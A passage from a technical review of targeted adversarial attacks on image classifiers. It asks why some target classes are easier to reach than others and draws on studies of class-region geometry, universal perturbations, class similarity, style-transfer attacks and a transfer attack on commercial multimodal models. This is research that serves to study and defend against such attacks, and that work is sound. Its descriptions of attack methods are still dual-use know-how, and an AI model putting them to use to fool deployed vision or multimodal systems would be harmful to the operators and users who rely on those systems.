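On ResNet-50, adversarial training made the mix more even for every class except bird and ship. The effect was weaker on WideResNet-70, where entropy rose for only six of the ten classes. Cat had one of the largest increases on ResNet-50 but the largest decrease on WideResNet-70. Entropy for bird fell on both models, while entropy for ship fell sharply on ResNet-50 but only slightly on WideResNet-70. Each class's figure is based on only ten images, so the average increase, 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.07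 on WideResNet-70, is more reliable than the result for any one class.

Paiton and colleagues interpret the more even mix as a sign that the classes near an image are less related to its meaning. Entropy alone can't establish that, because it measures how evenly the directions are divided among classes, regardless of which classes those are.

These results bear only indirectly on the choice of target because the attacks were untargeted, so each stopped at the first wrong class it reached. A class that was always slightly farther away than another would never appear among the classes found, even though it might be an easy target. The search also had to keep its directions at right angles to each other. If the shortest route to a class ran almost parallel to an earlier direction, the search had to skip it and could find that class only by a longer route.

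### How widely a class's region spreads

Another way to study a target's region is to sample images from inside it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. After doing this many times, they calculated how many directions the resulting images varied in. They used the participation ratio, which is

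(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction, and it equals the number of pixel values if the variation is the same in every direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, the more resistant ones had lower ratios, down to an average of about 250 for the best. Random noise was also farther from the class regions of the more resistant networks.

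A simple geometric model explains why spread and distance might be connected. If a region extends widely in d of the D directions, a random image can differ from it only in the other D − d. Each of these adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10 images, D is 3,072, so the squared distance to a region that spreads in very few directions is about 500.

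Some classes' regions shrank much more than others. On a network with moderate resistance, the ratio was 1,397 for dog and 3,016 for frog. On one of the most resistant networks, it was 80 for deer, 133 for dog and 140 for horse, well below the average for such networks. If distance depends on spread between classes within a network as well as between networks, adversarial training could make some targets much harder to reach while affecting others less.

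However, part of the connection comes from the sampling method. If a small change to random noise is enough to reach a class, the resulting images are still mostly noise and vary in nearly every direction, so a short distance automatically produces a high participation ratio. Salvatore and colleagues' main comparison also averages over classes, so it explains differences between networks better than differences between targets.

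### Image directions tied to a class

Research on universal perturbations revealed that some directions lead to the same class from most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same small change could make a network misclassify most photographs. Such changes tended to push images into just a few classes, although the method did not aim for any particular class.

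Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) proposed an explanation in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. For each target class, they moved images from all the other classes to the target's boundary and looked for directions in which the boundary curved similarly around many images. They then changed images along these directions and recorded the logits.

Moving images along the most positively curved directions raised the target's logit until it exceeded the others. The most negatively curved directions pushed images out of the target class, and the flattest had almost no effect. In one example, either adding or subtracting a pattern resembling "stray gashes" changed a network's answer from bird to frog. For most images, the target's logit followed a similar curve, differing mainly in its starting height.

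The networks also used these directions for ordinary classification. When Jetley and colleagues kept only the images' components along the most curved directions, a fairly small number of directions was often enough to preserve most of the accuracy. They argue that making a network insensitive to the directions that make it vulnerable would therefore also reduce its accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues' curvature values are less reliable than the connection they found between directions and classes. A ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, so its exact curvature is zero or undefined everywhere, and they had to estimate it over short distances. Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks with smooth responses. They also found that two earlier curvature formulas, closely related to the one Jetley and colleagues used, gave the wrong curvature for a sphere. These problems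 don't undermine the connection between directions and classes, because Jetley and colleagues confirmed it by changing images and observing the logits.

*Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) found the same connection in speech recognition. The researchers attacked a network that sorted short recordings into 12 classes. They perturbed recordings one at a time and extracted the main directions that the perturbations shared. For 84% of the first 50 directions, most misclassified recordings were labelled "left" or "unknown". When they extracted directions from random noise instead, the figure was 32%. The shared directions appeared only after they converted the sound waves into the frequency features that the network used.

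Zhang (2021), in *Data Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black Box Attack*, reports that the average logits for images with a universal perturbation were roughly proportional to the logits for the perturbation alone. The particular image therefore made little difference on average, which fits the similar curves that Jetley and colleagues found.

### What bending can do to the ranking of targets

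Jetley and colleagues' curves suggest how the linear formula could give the wrong distance to a target. If adding and subtracting a pattern both raise the target's logit, the curve must be flat somewhere in between. An image near that flat point has a very small gradient, so the formula will overestimate the distance.

Suppose the source's margin over target A is 4 − s², where s is the amount of such a pattern in the image. At s = 0.5, the margin is 3.75 and shrinking at a rate of 1 per unit of s, so the formula puts A 3.75 units away. The margin actually reaches zero at s = 2, only 1.5 units away. If target B's margin shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero 2 units away, the formula ranks B as easier to reach, even though A is closer. Curvature changes the order only when it affects some targets more than others.

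The boundary in this example is flat, since it lies at s = 2 whatever the rest of the image contains. The formula fails because the margin closes faster as the attack proceeds. The formula can also be exact when the boundary is curved everywhere, as it is when the target's region is a ball and the source's margin equals the distance to the ball's surface. Boundary curvature alone therefore doesn't show whether the ranking is wrong. Curvature matters more when a rival or a pixel limit forces the attack away from the shortest route, because a detour adds less distance if the boundary's sides bend towards the image and more if they bend away.

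Testing this would require three distances for each image and every possible target:

- the pairwise distance from the original logits and gradients
- the smallest change that would beat all the other classes at once if those gradients stayed constant
- the smallest change that a strong targeted attack actually finds

If the second distance ranked an image's targets more accurately than the first, rivals would explain the improvement. Any remaining errors would come from bending or from a weak attack. Recording the margin at each step towards the target would help separate these two causes, because bending would change the rate at which the margin closes. Recording which classes tie with the target at the end would also show whether a third class is limiting the attack.

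The test should include standard networks, since Paiton and colleagues' results suggest that the linear approximation works best on adversarially trained ones.

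## Whether similarity between two classes makes the attack easier

A more familiar explanation for uneven success is that similar classes are easier to confuse, so a cat is easier to pass off as a dog than as a truck. Unlike the shape of a class's region, this explanation doesn't require separate measurements on each network. Most experiments support some version of it, but they differ on what "similar" means, and the usual argument for it has a weak step.

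### Four meanings of similarity

Two classes can be similar in word meaning. Researchers often measure this with WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a tree of ever narrower categories. One common measure, the Wu–Palmer score, is

2 × (depth of the narrowest category containing both words) / (sum of the two words' depths)

Two dog breeds share a category deep in the tree, so their similarity score is close to 1. Two classes can also be similar because they look alike to a person, or because the network often confuses them on unaltered images. They can also be close inside the network, for instance because its final layer gives them weight vectors that point in similar directions.

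These kinds of similarity usually go together, but there are exceptions. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) compares classes by word meaning and by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Under the DeepFool attack, the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit. The pair's Wu–Palmer score, which measures similarity in meaning, is 0.46, and half of all ImageNet pairs score above 0.4. But the cosine between their weight vectors was 0.23, while 95% of pairs were below 0.1. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the confusion to similar visual patterns.

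Two classes can also be close in the network because of what surrounds the objects in the photographs. Eggnog doesn't look much like a mixing bowl, but the two classes had a cosine of 0.25 because photographs of eggnog usually have a bowl in them.

Mopuri and colleagues report that these cosines varied little across four networks, with an average variance of 0.0006. That is a standard deviation of about 0.025, which is small compared with 0.25 but not with the cosines for most pairs. The very similar pairs may therefore be the same across networks while the ranking of the other pairs differs.

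A high confusion rate doesn't guarantee an easy attack either. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* chose stand-ins for its target classes by running the victim model on pictures from classes it wasn't trained on and recording the labels it gave them. The model labelled many pictures of boats and many of small vehicles as "large vehicle". Yet the stronger of the two attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time when the small-vehicle class was the stand-in for "large vehicle", and 2.1% of the time when the boat class was.

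Some researchers define similarity by the attack itself. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) measures how far apart two handwritten digits are by the average size of the targeted perturbation between them. This measure may describe what a network has learned well, but it can't help explain why some targets are easy, because it defines similar classes as those that are easy to target from each other.

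### The argument from shared features

The case for similarity has three parts:

1. Similar classes share features, such as fur or wheels.
2. An image of one class therefore already gives the other a fairly high logit, so the starting margin is small.
3. A small margin takes only a small perturbation to close.

The third claim is the weak one because similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, the margin between two such classes closes more slowly as the input is perturbed.

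A simple case shows which effect wins. Suppose the final layer computes each logit by multiplying a list of features by the class's weight vector, that all weight vectors have length 1, and that the source's and target's vectors have cosine c. Suppose also that the image's features point exactly along the source's weight vector and have length k. The source's logit is k and the target's is kc, so

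margin = k(1 − c)

length of the weight difference = √(2 − 2c)

distance = k(1 − c) / √(2 − 2c) = k√((1 − c)/2)

The distance falls as c rises, so similarity makes the attack easier, but by much less than the drop in the margin suggests. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.75 cuts the margin by three quarters but the distance by only half. Brain coral and jackfruit have a cosine of 0.23, so their margin is 23% smaller than for unrelated classes and their distance is 12% smaller.

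For a fixed starting margin, similarity instead makes the attack harder. Closing the margin takes twice as much change at a cosine of 0.75 as at 0. In this model, similarity makes attacks easier only by reducing the starting margin.

Real images differ from the model in ways that could make the attack easier or harder. The distance depends on how strongly an image shows the features on which the two classes differ. A photograph that clearly shows the one marking that separates two dog breeds could be farther from the other breed than a blurred photograph of a dog is from the cat class. These distances are also measured in features, but an attacker changes pixels, and some features are easier to change that way than others.

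### Ninety pairs of classes

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so researchers can test every pair. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019), in *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, attacked a ResNet-50 with an automated search that altered pixels along a few lines or curves. They recorded the average number of queries, meaning trial images sent to the network, that a successful attack needed for each source and target. These averages sort clearly by kind of class:

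| Source | To an animal | To a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,767 | 2,953 |
| Vehicle | 3,970 | 2,442 |

The two same-kind figures average about 2,100 queries, compared with 3,460 for the two mixed ones. Animals and vehicles each appear once as source and once as target in both averages, so the gap can't be just because one kind is generally easier to attack.

The adjustments from the three-person example can separate the effect of a particular pairing from the general ease of its two classes. One adjustment per source and one per target account for about 62% of the variation among the 90 figures. Adding a single number for whether the two classes are of the same kind accounts for another 21%. The remaining 17% comes from all other differences between pairs and from chance.

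Broad similarity therefore matters a good deal here, but the particular classes involved matter more. The table cannot show which of the four meanings of similarity explains this, because animals and vehicles differ in all of them.

Jere and colleagues tried to explain the pairs with WordNet. Their scores match a common formula, 1 divided by one more than the number of steps between two words in the tree. Here are some of the pairs, with the number of queries predicted from the source and target adjustments alone:

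| Attack | WordNet similarity | Queries | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to car | 0.333 | 1,400 | 3,764 | −2,364 |
| Car to truck | 0.333 | 2,462 | 4,656 | −2,194 |
| Dog to cat | 0.200 | 677 | 1,885 | −1,208 |
| Cat to dog | 0.200 | 1,169 | 1,807 | −638 |
| Ship to plane | 0.167 | 704 | 1,648 | −944 |
| Plane to ship | 0.167 | 3,157 | 4,224 | −1,067 |
| Bird to plane | 0.067 | 889 | 1,397 | −508 |
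| Plane to bird | 0.067 | 1,456 | 2,128 | −672 |
| Bird to car | 0.071 | 2,322 | 1,529 | +793 |
| Car to bird | 0.071 | 4,227 | 3,625 | +602 |

Jere and colleagues still suspect that similarity in meaning plays a major role, but they conclude that a simple tree like WordNet can't capture it. The problem is clearest with birds. In WordNet, a bird is almost equally dissimilar to a plane and a car, but attacks between bird and plane are easier than predicted in both directions, while attacks between bird and car are harder than predicted in both.

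WordNet similarity scores correctly separate animals from vehicles. Every pair within either group scores at least 0.111, and every mixed pair scores at most 0.077. The scores fail on finer distinctions, where how the photographs look probably matters more than the words. Birds and planes, for example, both have wings and often appear against the sky.

Backgrounds may matter because some features are hard for an attack to imitate. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* attributes its low success against some targets, including "road", to the model's reliance on features such as colour. If so, the attack would be easier from a source image that already had the target's colours.

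These numbers call for caution. Jere and colleagues used 500 images, or five to six per pair if they spread them evenly. The averages leave out failed attacks, and the search could use pixel values outside the normal range. The number of queries measures how long the search took, which may not match the size of the smallest perturbation. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* found that forcing a particular class is relatively easy on larger images, so differences between pairs may be smaller there.

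### Pairs that are easier in one direction

Some of the same pairs were vulnerable to a very different attack. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel to try to move each image into each of the nine wrong classes. Across three networks, this worked in 17% to 23% of attempts on a modified version of the CIFAR-10 test images, and in 4% to 6% on the originals. Cats were much easier to turn into dogs than into cars, and the cat–dog pair was vulnerable on both sets of images.

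In most cases, attacks from class A to class B succeeded about as often as attacks from B to A. Similarity predicts this, since it is the same in both directions. But there were exceptions. For example, on the original images, ships often became airplanes, while airplanes rarely became ships. Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of a class's region could be responsible. Images in a long, thin region lie close to its edge, so they are easy to push out, but images from other classes are hard to push in.

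Jere and colleagues' figures show the same imbalance: ship to plane took 704 queries and plane to ship took 3,157. The adjustments explain most of it, because ships were the hardest target overall and planes one of the easiest. Ship to plane took 944 fewer queries than predicted, and plane to ship took 1,067 fewer. The similarity between the classes could therefore help equally in both directions, with the imbalance coming from how hard each class is to reach from any starting class. But that conclusion depends on adding the effects together, because the reductions are unequal as shares of the predictions, at 57% and 25%.

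The exceptions in the one-pixel study also varied between networks. A fixed property of the classes, such as what their names mean, can't explain that.

### Where the errors land among a thousand classes

With 1,000 classes, testing every pair takes a lot of computation, and researchers have more often looked at which wrong answers attacks produce. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues computed attacks on one network and tried them on others, using seven networks and 19,025 photographs that all seven classified correctly. Of the 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled another network, 71% were classified as one of the five classes that network had ranked highest for the original photograph.

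The errors also tended to stay within related groups. Of the adversarial examples made from photographs of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were classified as another member of the group. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that some of this is inevitable because ImageNet has 130 such classes, but only about 13% of the errors would stay in the group if they were spread evenly over all the wrong classes. Relative to an even spread, the effect is larger in smaller groups. Of the errors from the nine crustacean classes, 46.9% stayed among those classes, compared with 0.8% for an even spread.

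This is good evidence that related classes tend to be close, and so for the first two parts of the argument. It is weaker evidence about targeted attacks, because Ozbulak and colleagues counted any wrong answer from the second network and stopped each attack once the image had become adversarial. Both choices favour whichever wrong class is nearest. A dog breed may usually have some other breed nearby, even if many of the remaining breeds are harder to reach than a cat. In an extreme example of this, Mopuri and colleagues found that DeepFool, which looks for the nearest boundary, just swapped the top two labels in almost all cases.

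Pan, Ahmed and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, tried to predict before an attack which classes would become the wrong answers. They tested four measures of distance between classes in a network's features, and the best was a "hopping" distance. To measure it, they started from one image, moved to the images with the most similar features, then to those images' neighbours, and counted the steps needed to reach another class. The closer a class was to the source class, the more likely they judged it to become the wrong answer. They added these likelihoods over all source classes to list the four most susceptible targets.

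The list was 99.9% and 94.4% accurate on two CIFAR-10 networks, but only 64.8% accurate on pictures of clothing and 55.3% on handwritten digits. If accuracy means the share of errors that fell in the four listed classes, four classes picked at random from the ten would average 40%. Pan and colleagues observed that the network's features clearly separated the digit classes and that almost all of these classes were susceptible, so there was little pattern to find.

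Even the good results are weak evidence about pairs of classes, because summing over the sources gives each target a single score. The list would also perform well if inputs from every source tended to be misclassified as the same few classes. Pan and colleagues used only the fast gradient sign method, whose single step rarely reaches hard targets.

### Choosing targets by similarity

Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) tested the effect of similarity more directly in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, using five attacks on three ImageNet networks. For each source class, they chose the most and least similar labels as targets, using four measures of similarity. One was the Wu–Palmer score. For the other three, they turned the class names into vectors with two language models, BERT and TinyLlama, and with CLIP, a model trained on images together with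 text.

Average success against the most similar targets was 55.6% when similarity was measured with the Wu–Palmer score, 55.3% with CLIP, 47.7% with BERT and 45.9% with TinyLlama. Against the least similar targets, it was between 39.2% and 43.8%. The lowest figure was for CLIP, so average success with CLIP was 16 percentage points higher against the most similar targets than against the least similar.

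That advantage is real but modest for a comparison of opposite extremes, and it depends on the similarity measure. The two language models, which learned only from text, were worse than CLIP at picking easy targets, perhaps because CLIP's vectors partly reflect how the objects look. But WordNet, which uses no images, did as well as CLIP.

Some targets may be easier to reach than others regardless of the source class, which could also account for part of the gap. Filus and Cruz-Duarte note that WordNet gives many distant pairs the same score, so the sorting method determines which class counts as least similar. A few odd labels may therefore have served as the "least similar" target for many sources. If those labels were hard to reach from any source, the comparison would overstate the effect of similarity.

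The most recent evidence concerns multimodal models, which can answer questions about images. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that alters a photograph to make a model describe it as if it were a chosen target photograph. The researchers tested 12 models on 1,000 pairs of photographs and used CLIP to measure how similar the two photographs in each pair were before the attack.

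On all 12 models, the pairs were slightly more similar in successful attacks than in failed ones. Average similarity was 0.474 for successes and 0.466 for failures on six open models, and 0.475 and 0.466 on six commercial ones. Jia and colleagues call this a descriptive association and do not claim that similarity caused the success. The agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because all 12 were tested on the same pairs.

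The scoring might even create such a small difference. An attack counted as successful if another model judged the description of the altered photograph similar enough to the description of the target. When two photographs are similar, their descriptions may partly match before the attack.

Some results contradict the idea that similarity makes the attack easier. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, monkeys were the best source for the target "snake". For "beetle", terriers were the best source, at 51%, ahead of butterflies and crabs, which are much closer to beetles in both meaning and appearance. Fungi were the worst, at 16%.

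The method may have contributed to this. The attack favoured changes that moved an image's features both towards the stand-in class and away from their starting point, so a source that began close to the target may have had less to gain. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* suggests only that unforeseen interactions between the source's and target's features were responsible.

### A test that isolates similarity

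None of these experiments holds the starting margin fixed, so they can't show whether similar targets are easier only because they start with higher logits or whether similarity also helps in some other way.

An experimenter could test the effect of similarity by taking a photograph and finding two wrong classes that score below the source class by the same margin, one similar to the source class and one not. The two classes should also be about equally easy to reach from other source classes. The experimenter would then use a strong white-box attack to measure the minimum perturbation needed to reach each one, and repeat the test on many photographs.

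Using the same photograph for both targets matters because some photographs are easily misclassified whatever the attack. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) found in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* that, for about half of their 19,025 photographs, ordinary noise or a change in contrast was enough to make at least one of seven networks misclassify the image. Drawing a different random set of 1,000 photographs could change an attack's success rate by up to 12.5 percentage points.

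This comparison still uses two different targets. An experimenter could hold the target fixed as well by training two networks on slightly different data, chosen to change how similar two classes are. Photographs of cats and trucks would share an added visual pattern in one network's training data, while each class would have its own pattern in the other's. The experimenter would then attack cat photographs with "truck" as the target, comparing only photographs with equal starting margins on the two networks.

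Under the simple model, similarity should make these attacks harder, because closing the same margin takes a larger perturbation when the two classes have similar gradients. If the similar target still needed a smaller perturbation, the cause would have to be something the simple model leaves out, such as gradients that change as the image is perturbed or shared features that are unusually easy to alter through pixels.

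## Classes that are easy or hard targets from every starting point

Some classes are easy targets from almost any source class. Similarity can't explain this, because it is a property of a pair of classes. In a matrix of attack success rates, an easy target has a column of high rates, and a hard target has a column of low rates.

Research on individual classes often measures how easily an attack can move a class's own images to any other class, rather than how easily it can move other images into that class. An attack can find the first easy and the second hard, so the classes with the lowest accuracy under attack may not be the easiest targets.

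### Easy to leave and easy to enter

Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, measured both properties on six adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10. For leaving, they used the share of a class's images that a network still classified correctly. For entering, they defined the Class False Positive Score:

score of class c = (images of other classes that the network labels c) / (all images that the network mislabels)

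The scores of all the classes add up to 1, so with ten classes the average is 0.1.

The two measures picked out different classes. Under an untargeted attack that could change each pixel value by 8/255, the networks classified deer correctly least often, but the errors went mostly to cat. On unaltered images, the networks had below-average accuracy on bird, deer and dog but mistook relatively few other images for them. They mistook more for airplane and cat. Cat still had the highest score when noise, blur, fog or compression had degraded the images, so errors go to cat even without an attack.

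A small part of this contrast comes from how the score is calculated. A class's own errors count in the denominator but never in the numerator, which lowers the score of any class with many errors. Suppose each of ten classes has 100 images, the network mislabels 60 deer and 20 images from each other class, and each class's errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Deer then scores 0.083 and the others 0.102, although no class attracts errors more than another. This effect is too small to explain why cat stands out.

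Like any count of untargeted errors, the score can miss a class that is an easy target but rarely the nearest wrong class. Medi and colleagues therefore also ran a targeted attack, which succeeded more often with cat as the target than with deer. They tested only one ResNet-50 at a budget of 2/255, so this evidence is much narrower than the evidence on which classes errors fall into.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, found a different relation between leaving and entering a class. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the classes that attracted more errors tended to be less robust. That network was markedly less accurate on cats than on the other classes, with and without an attack, which made cat an easy class to leave as well.

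Both patterns can occur, because two things that make a class weak have opposite effects on how easy it is to enter. Suppose images lie along a single line, with class A's spread evenly from 0 to 4 and class B's from 6 to 10. The boundary is at 5, and an attacker can move an image by 2, so a quarter of each class's images can cross. If training puts the boundary at 4.5 instead, 37.5% of A's images can cross into B, but only 12.5% of B's can cross into A. Like the deer class, A is now easier to leave and harder to enter.

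If the boundary stays at 5 but both classes move towards it, so that A's images end where B's begin, half of each class's images can cross. Both classes are then easier to leave and to enter. A class this close to several others would resemble the cat class in Sun and colleagues' network.

One of their experiments supports the crowding explanation. They retrained the network without car, frog, ship and truck, the four classes that had done best. The highest error for any class under attack was 80.5%, compared with 81.2% with all ten classes. Removing four possible wrong answers hardly helped the weakest class, so the attack must still have been able to move its images into other wrong classes among airplane, bird, cat, deer, dog and horse.

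### Hard on one network and easy on another

A targeted universal perturbation is a demanding test of whether a class is an easy target from every starting point, because one fixed change has to work on photographs from all the other classes. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, built these perturbations by going through a set of images and adding a small step towards the target whenever that step worked, while keeping the total change within a size limit.

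On two CIFAR-10 networks, a perturbation 5% as long as a typical image (in the L2 norm) reached every one of the ten classes more than 80% of the time. Differences were clearer on ImageNet, where they tried three targets. With a perturbation 6% as long as a typical image, the success rates on new images were:

| Target | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% | 55.2% | 66.5% |
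| Stone wall | 46.7% | 48.1% | 74.4% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Random perturbations of the same size succeeded less than 1% of the time. Broccoli was the hardest target on all three networks, but the easiest was golf ball on the two VGG networks and stone wall on ResNet-50. The VGG networks have nearly the same design, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the classes than the fact that broccoli was also hardest on ResNet-50. At 8%, all the rates were higher and broccoli was still the hardest target on every network.

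The difference between networks is much larger for the universal attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. The attack computes a perturbation using only CLIP, an image-and-text model. The perturbation shifts CLIP's vector for an image in the direction from the text for its own class to the text for the target class. The researchers tested the perturbation on other networks with a budget of 32/255. The rates below are for CIFAR-100, and each averages several networks of the same design.

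| Design | Bicycle | Cup | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 95.3% | 65.3% | 14.6% |
| VGG | 90.9% | 75.8% | 26.5% |
| MobileNet | 95.6% | 79.9% | 15.5% |
| ShuffleNet | 85.0% | 63.7% | 21.2% |
| RepVGG | 94.8% | 71.7% | 25.6% |
| ViT | 97.4% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Swin | 96.2% | 96.3% | 87.1% |

The first five designs are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. ViT and Swin are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with each other. Road looks like a hard target on every convolutional design, but on the transformers it is nearly as easy a target as bicycle. Road's average of 40.5% is therefore not representative of any of the seven designs, unlike bicycle's 93.6%, which is fairly representative of them all. Whether a class is a hard target depends on the network as well as the class.

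Whether the network's design causes the difference is less clear. The version of CLIP behind the attack was a vision transformer, so the perturbation may transfer better to other transformers. Pretraining or accuracy could also explain the difference. The researchers fine-tuned ViT and Swin from pretrained weights, and these networks correctly classified 91% to 94% of unaltered images, compared with 70% to 77% for the convolutional networks.

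Other classes are hard targets on every architecture. On ImageNet, the same method reached "Labrador retriever" between 17.1% and 38.8% of the time, with ViT and Swin near the bottom of that range. Success rates for the four other targets averaged between 64.4% and 69.7%.

Labrador is probably a hard target partly because ImageNet has so many other dog breeds. A perturbation might make a photograph look like a dog to the network but leave another breed ranked first. Labrador was among the network's top five answers 63.4% of the time on average, 40 percentage points more often than it was first. For the other targets, that gap was between 20 and 26 points. However, those targets reached the top five at least 87% of the time, so Labrador was also harder to get into the top five.

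Universal perturbations can exaggerate a class's resistance, because every photograph may be able to reach that class, but each with a different perturbation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* finds the smallest perturbation that works for each image separately. On photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, some targets needed substantially larger perturbations than others, but no pair of source and target was practically out of reach. Success rose with perturbation size along a similar curve for every target, shifted towards larger or smaller perturbations.

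### An attack that reverses the order

Cat is an easy target for attacks that make small changes to pixels. It was easy to reach on Medi and colleagues' ResNet-50, and the CLIP-based attack reached it 96.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, more often than car, dog or horse. Cat is one of the hardest targets for a different kind of attack.

Zhou, Pei and Zhan (2022), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution*, replaced an image's style with that of a picture from the target class. Style here means the average and spread of the features that a separate network computes in several of its early layers. These statistics capture colours and textures but not where things are. The method alters the image until its statistics match the target picture's, while limiting how much the features that represent its content change. It does not limit how much any pixel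 can change. For example, a horse keeps its outline but takes on the colours and textures of a picture of a frog.

They tried this on eight CIFAR-10 networks, including two adversarially trained ones.

| Target | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 90.2% | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Frog | 90.6% | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| Deer | 71.7% | 65.3% | 81.3% |
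| Airplane | 74.0% | 46.8% | 65.9% |
| Ship | 61.3% | 32.3% | 63.6% |
| Bird | 58.8% | 48.0% | 55.9% |
| Horse | 49.5% | 25.2% | 48.2% |
| Car | 45.9% | 19.4% | 44.7% |
| Cat | 56.9% | 35.1% | 44.0% |
| Dog | 47.1% | 42.3% | 43.6% |

Zhou and colleagues say that attacks reached more than 90% success against frog and deer, and around 50% against cat and dog. The first figure is too high for most of the networks, since frog passed 90% on three of the eight and deer on only one. But deer was an easier target than cat on all eight.

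The kind of attack is the most likely explanation for the reversed order. Adversarial training can't explain it, because both studies tested adversarially trained networks. Medi and colleagues found that cat was an easier target than deer on theirs, while Zhou and colleagues found that deer was easier by at least 30 percentage points on both of theirs. The networks and training details also differ between the studies, so the cleanest test would run both attacks on one network.

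A class is an easy target if the network recognises it by features that the attack can easily change, and these differ between kinds of attack. When every pixel value can move by only 2/255, an attacker can add a faint pattern but can't replace a background. A style attack can repaint the whole picture but must keep the animal's shape.

For example, Zhou and colleagues found that a network would label a picture of a forest as deer, even with no animal in it. Repainting an image in forest colours and textures could therefore be enough to get it labelled as deer. One guess is that cats are harder to reach because networks recognise them more by their faces and outlines. Changing the colours and textures would then supply few of the features needed, and the original animal's outline would make the cat label less likely.

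Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that frogs and deer have distinctive styles, while cats and dogs have styles similar to those of other classes. They inferred this from the success rates and did not measure how distinctive each style was. The explanation also fits trucks badly, because photographs of trucks and cars presumably have similar styles, yet truck was the easiest target on average and car was among the hardest.

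Success also depends on which picture supplies the style. When Zhou and colleagues changed how they chose it, success on the ordinary ResNet-18 rose from 66% to 80% for truck and fell from 69% to 55% for ship. Small differences in the table may therefore come from the choice of picture. The gap between deer and cat is large enough to make that explanation less likely.

### Possible causes

Medi and colleagues suggest that the cat class attracts errors because photographs of cats vary so much. To include them all, a network might need a complicated region for the class, with boundaries that are easy to reach from almost anywhere. They did not test this explanation.

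The variation explanation fits the unusually low spread of deer's region on one of Salvatore and colleagues' most resistant networks, which could make deer a distant target. Variation could also explain why the style attack reverses the order. If cats appear in many settings, no single picture's style represents the class, whereas the style of a forest picture may represent deer. Variation would then help explain both results, but nobody has shown that it operates in either.

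An experimenter could test whether variation among a class's training photographs affects how often attacks reach that class. Several networks would each train on the same number of cat photographs, but the photographs would be more alike for some networks than for others. If variation is responsible, small-perturbation attacks should reach cat less often as the photographs become more alike, and style attacks should reach it more often. The number of photographs has to stay fixed because changing how common a class is could also move its boundaries.

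*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* attributes the resistance of classes such as road and Labrador to reliance on the hard-to-imitate features mentioned earlier, which include colour and coarse patterns across much of the image. This is plausible for road, because a limit of 32/255 allows a strong fine texture but can't turn a green field into grey asphalt.

However, the researchers took this explanation from earlier work and did not check which features their networks used. For it to fit their results, the transformers must also have relied on colour much less than the convolutional networks, where colour supposedly protected the road class, because the attack had the same budget on every network. Changing the colours of real road photographs would test this. If it is true, convolutional networks should fail to recognise the recoloured roads more often than transformers do.

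There is more experimental evidence about density, though on a narrower question. Gao, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation Towards Easy Samples Improves Targeted Adversarial Transferability*, argue that a transfer attack should aim for the parts of the target class where training images are densest. Different networks have trained on many examples there and should give similar outputs, so a perturbation that works on one is more likely to work on another.

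They define the density around an image as the number of training images of its class within a chosen distance, divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. They prove an upper limit on how much two networks' average outputs can differ there, assuming that the networks nearly agree on the training images in the neighbourhood. The limit is lower where density is higher, but it becomes weaker as the number of dimensions grows, and their illustration uses 200 points in just two dimensions.

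Density is hard to measure directly for images, so Gao and colleagues looked for easy examples instead. These are training images on which a partly trained network already has a low loss (the error that training minimizes), and whose loss changes little when the pixels change. In their theory and their two-dimensional example, such images tend to lie in dense regions.

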